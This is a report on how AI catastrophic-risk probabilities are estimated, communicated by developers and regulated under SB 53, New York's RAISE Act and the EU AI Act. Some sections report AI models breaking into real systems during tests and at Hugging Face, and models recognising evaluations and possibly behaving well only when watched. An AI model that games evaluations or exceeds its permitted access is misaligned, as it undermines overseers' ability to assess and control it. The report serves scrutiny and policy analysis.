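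In an interview a week later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. This is compatible with his coin-flip estimate. A steady 10% a year would give only 27% over three years, but he thought much of the risk lay beyond the first year, and the coin-flip estimate assumed developers went at full speed.

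Reporters made both statements firmer. Constantin (2026) quotes the board member's exact words, but the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned a rough comparison into a point estimate. Wells's subheading was "AI will probably kill most of us", but Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely way for most people in the room to die. The most likely of many causes can have a probability well below 50%.

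| Who and when | Event | Time window | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities causing over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | 21.5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
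| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI causing the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover if development continues at full speed | Three years | About 50% |

Others have given figures in the same range. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

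The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for estimating when powerful AI will arrive. In January 2026 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave an 80% range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November, its forecasters gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are estimates of timing, though people often quote them as if they measured danger. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe also requires estimating how likely such AI is to cause one, as in Carlsmith's chain.

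Most of these probabilities are not low, unlike the weekly chances of 1% or less in the earthquake warnings. If Christiano's figure is right, even very expensive precautions would be justified, so the main question is whether to believe it.

### What seismologists have that AI forecasters lack

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the earthquake catalogue, or of the rule that links the number of small earthquakes to the number of large ones. There have been AI incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody knows how many of that size to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two are related in any regular way.

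Seismologists can also use old records because faults change slowly. AI developers release more capable systems every few months, so a safe year with one generation is weak evidence about the next. Christiano said that developments over the previous three to six months had alarmed him, citing hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Prospective tests like those of earthquake models would come too late, because the systems described in a long-term AI forecast would be obsolete before anyone could score it.

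The third difference is that some forecasters help to build the hazard. Seismologists' work does not affect the chance of an earthquake, but a developer who estimates a 25% risk can change that risk by slowing down or improving security. People in the industry who give estimates are therefore partly forecasting their own behaviour, and should state what they assume about it. They also have mixed motives, since a high estimate can advertise how powerful a product is and a low one can discourage regulation. If a warning persuades companies to slow down and no catastrophe follows, nobody will know whether the warning prevented one or was mistaken.

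Developers can examine a model before releasing it and try to provoke dangerous behaviour, which seismologists cannot do with a fault. Such tests can reveal a specific danger, but it is hard to derive a probability of global catastrophe from them.

### Whether to give numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on these figures. They considered three grounds for trusting a probability. The first is past cases, which insurers can count, but there are no past extinctions from AI. The second is theory, such as the well-tested physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, but a forecaster's record on ordinary questions does not show skill at judging rare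 disasters. The usual scoring rules penalise forecasters very little for exaggerating every tiny risk.

They also suspected that the figures were too high, partly because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to work on it. They argued that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on estimates that reasonable people can reject.

Later evidence supports their point about forecasting skill, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was not correlated with any particular view of extinction risk. Their suspicion that the estimates are exaggerated looks less well supported. Selection effects do raise the figures in some groups, but both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve.

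One reply is that governments have to judge the probability anyway. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. A government that rejects the precaution as too expensive is acting as if the chance of the catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. Such confidence is hard to defend under the 2008 formula, because it would require a very reliable argument that AI is safe. This is a good answer to anyone who treats an unknown risk as zero, but it doesn't help governments choose between estimates of 1% and 20%.

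Another reply is that many rough guesses can be more accurate together than separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes this point while conceding that its respondents are probably not accurate forecasters. The median forecasts in the 2022 tournament were much better than those of typical individuals. But averaging removes only the errors on which people differ, so it doesn't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve slowly.

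Readers can also see disagreements in numerical estimates that they would miss in verbal ones. In September 2026, two months before his lectures, Christiano warned of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported. A listener could have taken that to mean 1% or 40%. His later figures were rough, but they gave critics a specific claim to dispute.

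A range of estimates is often enough to make a decision. Suppose outside testing of AI models costs $2 billion a year and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. By the cost-loss rule that seismologists recommended to Italy, the testing is worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%, so someone who believes the chance is between 1% and 8% should support it. The same person should oppose a pause that costs $500 billion a year and halves the risk, because it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. Someone whose range is 2% to 30% could not decide about the pause from the range alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive measures than against cheap ones.

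Scenarios describe what could happen under different conditions instead of giving a single overall probability. A government can learn from LEAP's comparison of slow and rapid progress that speed matters, even if the exact percentages are inaccurate. But a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely.

Indicators are observable signs that officials choose in advance, along with the actions they will take if the signs appear. They serve the same purpose as the probability thresholds that Jordan's commission recommended to Italy. For AI, an indicator could be a model that helps people with little training make a biological weapon, or one that breaks out of a test environment. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher whom Hall interviewed, declined to predict the future but thought recent break-ins by AI agents were reason enough to improve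 security.

The main weakness of indicators is that developers control many of them. The forecasters in Epoch AI's study gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion to high during 2025. Nobody can say whether they were right, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories that April.

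## What developers and their staff have told the public, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

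Rivals could agree on the sentence partly because it gave no probability, date or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 0.1%, since even a 0.1% chance of everyone dying would justify a lot of effort to prevent it. The public therefore learned that the signatories were worried, but not to what degree. Developers have since published much longer documents, most of which don't give a probability either.

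| Channel | Author | Main audience | How it expresses the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | A nonprofit, with executives and scientists as signatories | Governments and the public | Words only |
| Safety framework | The developer | Governments, customers and staff | Capability levels |
| System card | The developer, for each new model | Customers and researchers | Test scores, capability levels and words such as "low" |
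| Risk report | The developer | Researchers and outside reviewers | Graded words such as "unlikely" |
| Prospectus | The company and its lawyers | Investors | Words such as "could" |
| Social media posts | Individual employees | Anyone | Sometimes a personal probability |

### Capability levels

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. Each developer defines levels of dangerous capability and promises particular safeguards once a model reaches them. These levels resemble the thresholds that Jordan's commission recommended to Italy, but they usually concern what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is.

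A model's capability is different from the risk it poses. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. The yearly chance of at least one success then rises from about 1% to nearly 10%. If only one group tries, it rises from 0.1% to 1%. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the risk differs about tenfold. Developers can test what a model can do much more easily than they can count the people who would misuse it. That is a good reason to use capability levels, but it also limits what the public can learn about risk from them.

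Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

### From test results to "threshold not crossed"

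On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and judged that it had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across tests from Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited how far Opus 5.5 could stand in for a scarce expert.

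The verdict is therefore only as secure as the one on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had earlier described its verdict on Mythos 5 as much less clear than those on previous models. The weapons passage in the Opus 5.5 summary repeats neither qualification, so someone who reads only that summary will probably think Anthropic was more confident than it was.

A reader could also wrongly take "not CB-2" to mean that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and relies on safeguards to stop users from getting that help. The CB-2 verdict does not cover how well those safeguards work.

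Anthropic also assessed whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. It found that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. That finding does not rule out a steady 1.8-fold speed-up, which would fit a year's progress into less than seven months.

Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with this verdict. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did some of that testing and describes its role more narrowly. It had access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. METR did not aim to verify Anthropic's compliance with any particular threshold, and it did not assess whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend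 (its alignment). METR's results are useful evidence, but the phrase "external testing" could easily lead readers to think that an outsider had checked the verdict itself.

Developers can also rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic changed the wording of both its biological and its research thresholds in August 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new biological threshold covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, and not the other ways a model could help. He expects any developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to change the threshold. That may sometimes be sensible, since a developer learns from each model what the old wording missed. But a developer about to release a product is under the kind of pressure that Jordan's commission wanted officials to avoid by setting thresholds in advance.

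### What Anthropic means by "low"

For the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, Anthropic uses words instead of levels. The table lists its models in order of release.

| Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the first version of the summary, corrected to "very low" on 25 June 2026 |
| Opus 5 | "Very low" |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | "Low" |
| Opus 5.5 | "Low" |

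Anthropic (2026) noted in the changelog that the June correction brought the summary into line with a later section of the same card. It was an honest correction of a drafting error, but few readers could have spotted the error, because "low" and "very low" look equally plausible without numbers.

Anthropic raised the rating in September, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. In July the company had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall reports that the company first described these mainly as operational failures, but in September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Raising the rating was the right response to that evidence, but the public cannot tell whether the estimated risk went from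 one in a million to one in 100,000 or from 0.5% to 2%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the fullest argument for the rating. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It judges that each argument shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment.

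Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. Two checks each catch 70% of flawed models and never flag a sound one. If the checks fail independently, passing both cuts the chance of a flaw to about 2%. If the second check misses every flawed model that the first one missed, the chance falls only to 7%. A model that recognizes when someone is testing it could pass many different checks for that reason alone, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument.

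The word "low" also applies only to particular models and particular dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about an earlier model, to make clear that some passages did not cover all future alignment risks. Readers can easily mistake a limited statement for a broader one, as an official in L'Aquila did when he or she took Calvi's remarks about past damage for a forecast.

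### Models that know they are being tested

On its launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic called the model its strongest performer so far on an automated behavioural audit that runs Claude through thousands of simulated situations, but acknowledged that its alignment testing still had limits. The system card also includes less flattering results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in practice, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

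The audit result is harder to interpret because the model often seemed to know it was being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. They judged that Opus 5.5 had treated the situation as a test, and let this influence a real choice, in 36% of its audit transcripts. The figure for Mythos 5.2, released in November, was 43%. cheema finds Anthropic's description of these figures confusing and complains that the company barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

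Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse. Models that guess the purpose wrongly may therefore look more dangerous than they are. These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary carelessness, but not about a model that works out what the testers want and behaves well only while they are watching.

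Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A launch page would be more informative if it included this explanation.

### Two posts in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a week after Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from its newest model as low, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. He had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote on X that both were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he did not give a probability. He complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. *An Anthropic researcher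 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he did not call the safety work fake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He also considered the risk from existing models low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026).

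Hubinger's figure is compatible with the "low" in his employer's system cards, because the cards rate existing models and he was mostly worried about more capable ones that may follow. But someone who read only the cards could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's experts were not very worried about AI. Even an honest "low" for a current model can falsely reassure people about the technology if it appears without the longer-term estimate.

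The posts were short, but the press still changed them. Maxwell's article has the details right, including the low current risk, but its headline gave "10%" instead of "more than 10%" and omitted the distinction between current and future models. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) gave Hubinger's figure as the chance that AI "could kill humans", which omits the word "all" and so could describe a single fatal accident.

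The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined the two posts into a claim neither man had made. The probability came from Hubinger and the deadline from Coxon's remark about the end of the decade, but the headline attributed both to Coxon. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, and fewer if the danger grows as models improve. The article gives Hubinger's time window correctly but quotes him as saying there is "no plan", omitting the word "yet".

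Hubinger could have made such mistakes less likely by stating the low current risk and the high future risk in the same sentence, though a headline writer might still have cut one of them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Hubinger wrote his post. The next day, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), Semafor called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how the company's lawyers would word it. A prospectus describes a company to possible investors, who can sue if it misleads them, so companies word it far more carefully than people word posts on X.

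Reuters saw an unpublished version of Anthropic's S-1 in late September. The Straits Times reported that risk factors took up roughly 80 of its 261 main pages, nearly twice as many as the description of the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had used about 38 of 277 pages for risk factors in its own filing. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in that version.

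The length of Anthropic's risk section is weaker evidence of unusual danger than it seems. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compared the word counts of several technology companies' risk sections. Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400. Much of Anthropic's section concerns ordinary business problems such as long-term computing contracts.

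*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the filing's central passage, in which Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic does not say in this passage whether it shares the concerns, and it gives no probability. Amodei has publicly given a 10–25% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe, which Nolan describes more specifically as the chance that AI destroys humanity.

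Other passages are more informative. Anthropic told investors that:

- models' possible awareness of its tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety";
- some capabilities may come to light only after release, when they have already caused a serious incident;
- its safeguards are incomplete and people have circumvented them;
- its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures;
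- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

In the central passage, the danger depends on whether appropriate safeguards are in place. An investor who read that passage without the admission about safeguards might assume they were.

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and noted that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. They were making different comparisons, since the filing is alarming next to other companies' prospectuses but mild next to what Hubinger wrote. A list of everything that could go wrong also does not show investors which items the company thinks likely. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, reviews such filings but does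 not vouch for them. Anthropic states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, as is standard in American prospectuses.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Hubinger kept his job after describing the risk in more alarming terms than his employer's documents did. The next month, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of how freely its staff could speak, even to outside evaluators.

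On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

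The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it most eagerly against people who embarrass it. To decide between them, outsiders would need to see what the researchers sent to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less, much as seismologists feared that the L'Aquila verdict would discourage honest advice. The public would then lose information too,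 because evaluators such as METR rely on staff to tell them where to look.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics have long suspected that developers talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. The State of AI, a little-known news site, argues that the subject has given Anthropic "product differentiation" by setting it apart as the safety-conscious company. According to the site, discussing extinction had few consequences for the company until it had to put the risks in a filing that its officers and directors sign.

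The company's own words give the charge some support. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI. According to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), it also presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, which makes the danger a reason to invest. The Straits Times reports that in a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That figure is a rough measure of safety work at best, since some safety research needs little computing, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the technology has a substantial chance of killing everyone.

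Coxon answered the charge by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, though nobody outside those conversations can check this. But he had quit his job and said he was leaving the industry, so he had no product to sell. Hubinger's post is even harder to explain as advertising, because he told customers and future shareholders that his company had no plan yet for the problem it was founded to solve.

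The marketing theory also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell are worried. LEAP's panel, which includes economists and policy researchers, gave a median estimate of up to 10% for a global catastrophe by 2100, which would alarm most buyers of AI products.

Commercial motives can distort reassurances as well. A hospital or bank choosing a model wants to hear that it is the best-behaved one yet, so a developer has at least as much reason to exaggerate the model's good behavior as to exaggerate the danger. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests therefore deserve the most weight, such as Hubinger's admission about the missing plan or Anthropic's warning to investors that it may be unable to measure how safe its models are.

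## Laws on statements about catastrophic AI risk, 2025 to 2026

Until 2026, an American AI developer that exaggerated or played down the danger of its models risked little more than criticism, unless it broke general laws against deceiving customers or investors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, introduced specific rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first safety law for the most advanced AI.

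### California's SB 53

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its rules apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that also has annual revenue above $500 million.

According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

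- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm that builds up over many incidents. If a model helped 100 unconnected attackers kill ten people each, the 1,000 deaths would not legally count as a catastrophe. But the legal threshold is far lower than the ones forecasters often use. LEAP's experts thought an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was far more likely than one that kills over a tenth of humanity. A developer that calls catastrophic risk "low" therefore needs to explain which kind of catastrophe it means.

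Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found and how far outsiders were involved. They can include this summary in a system card. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the policy group that recommended such disclosure cited the example of tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. But the law sets no standard for the tests and does not require a probability, so a developer can comply by reporting that the risk is "low".

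SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such claims about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer that breaks the ban can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. SB 53 also forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead the public, but sets no fine for doing so because its penalty clause covers only large developers.

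Prosecutors in L'Aquila had to show how a reassurance had changed the behaviour of particular people who later died. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can act before a disaster, because the law does not require proof that anyone relied on a statement or came to harm.

### What legislators changed before passing it

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because he thought regulating only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so the same criticism applies to it.

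Legislators then narrowed SB 53 itself. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The table compares the final law with earlier versions of the bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described.

| Provision | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |
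| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Misleading statements | Banned | Banned, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

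Lowering the death threshold was the only change that made the law stricter. Dropping the audits probably did the most to weaken the ban on misleading statements, because outsiders who read that a risk is "low" can't tell whether the company's own tests support this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

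Legislators also made some kinds of incident reportable only if someone dies or is injured. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have accepted the original one.

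*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the state some power to check their claims. That is a reasonable aim when nobody knows which precautions work, but the final law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking what they say.

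### Applying the ban to three invented statements

Suppose a large developer announces, "Our new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon," a week after its own tests found that the model gave beginners expert-level help. This statement clearly breaks the ban. It would probably do so even if the spokesperson had not read the test results and sincerely believed it, because the statement would be honest but not reasonable. De Bernardinis made a similar mistake in L'Aquila when he reassured people before he heard from the experts.

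Suppose a chief executive who wants the government to license AI companies warns, "There is a 50% chance that our model will cause mass deaths this year," although the company's own estimate is 1%. SB 53's ban applies equally to exaggerating and understating a risk, so this warning also breaks it. But the executive could easily avoid the ban by saying "AI" instead of "our model", since it covers only a developer's own models. The Attorney General would also need internal documents to prove the exaggeration, because no record of past catastrophes could show that 50% is wrong.

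The third developer publishes an honest estimate: "We think there is a 1% chance that this model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people in the next year. This is our judgement, and the true figure could be several times higher." Eight months later, terrorists use the model to kill 80 people. The attack does not show that the statement was false, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. The Attorney General would have to find out what the company knew when it published the figure. If its analysts had said 5% and its managers had changed this to 1%, the good-faith exception would not protect the company. If 1% was the analysts' real conclusion and they had sound reasons for it, the exception should apply.

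The exception is therefore sensible, although legislators added it in response to the bill's opponents. Without it, companies would have more reason to fear that a court would judge an estimate by its outcome. But SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith, and a judge may doubt a developer's good faith after 80 deaths. Developers can best protect themselves by publishing their reasoning along with their estimates.

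It is also unclear whose statements count as the company's. A chief executive's speech probably counts, but Hubinger's post about a risk of more than 10% that AI kills everyone probably does not, because he described it as his personal view and was not writing only about Anthropic's models.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

Without audits, the Attorney General will often have to rely on employees to report that a public statement contradicts a company's own tests. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting this, or from using contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

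An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company then loses unless it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is strong, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments limited it to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents are mainly catastrophes, deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and dangerous deception of the developer by a model.

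To be protected, these employees must also report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53 would not cover anything told to METR by the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. The law does not protect posts on X either, and Hubinger's warning about the next decade may have been too general to count as a "specific" danger.

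California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the government. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger that breaks no law has less protection. Federal law also protects employees who report suspected securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In cases with penalties above $1 million, the SEC can pay them 10% to 30% of the money it collects.

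### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is nearly a copy of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version has the same definition of catastrophic risk, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

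New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's financial regulator will have broad power to write further rules, which no California agency has under SB 53. The regulator might be able to use that power to require developers to describe risk in more detail than a word such as "low". Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

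The European Union (EU) relies more on what developers tell regulators than on what they tell the public. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the European Commission can also add models trained with less computation because of their capabilities.

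A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The last is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its own framework in April 2025. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but must publish a summary only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

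| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Misleading the public about catastrophic risk | Specific ban | Specific ban | No specific ban, only general consumer law |
| Misleading the regulator | Covered by the same ban | Covered by the same ban | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
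| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The New York penalties, which a later State Senate bill reprints, apply only to large developers, as in California. A company with €10 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to €300 million. European officials can therefore punish a company much more severely for misleading them, but a European resident who reads a reassuring launch page has no law specific to AI risk to rely on.

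### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Donald Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT thinks the California and New York laws may be prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to block it.

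Members of Congress have drafted several bills. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to override state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a September Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws, but would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Smith and two colleagues wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that they expect the differences between states to continue but think a federal standard has become possible.

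If Congress overrode SB 53 without passing its own ban on misleading statements, the public would again have to depend on general consumer law, and investors on securities law.

### When a risk factor in a prospectus misleads

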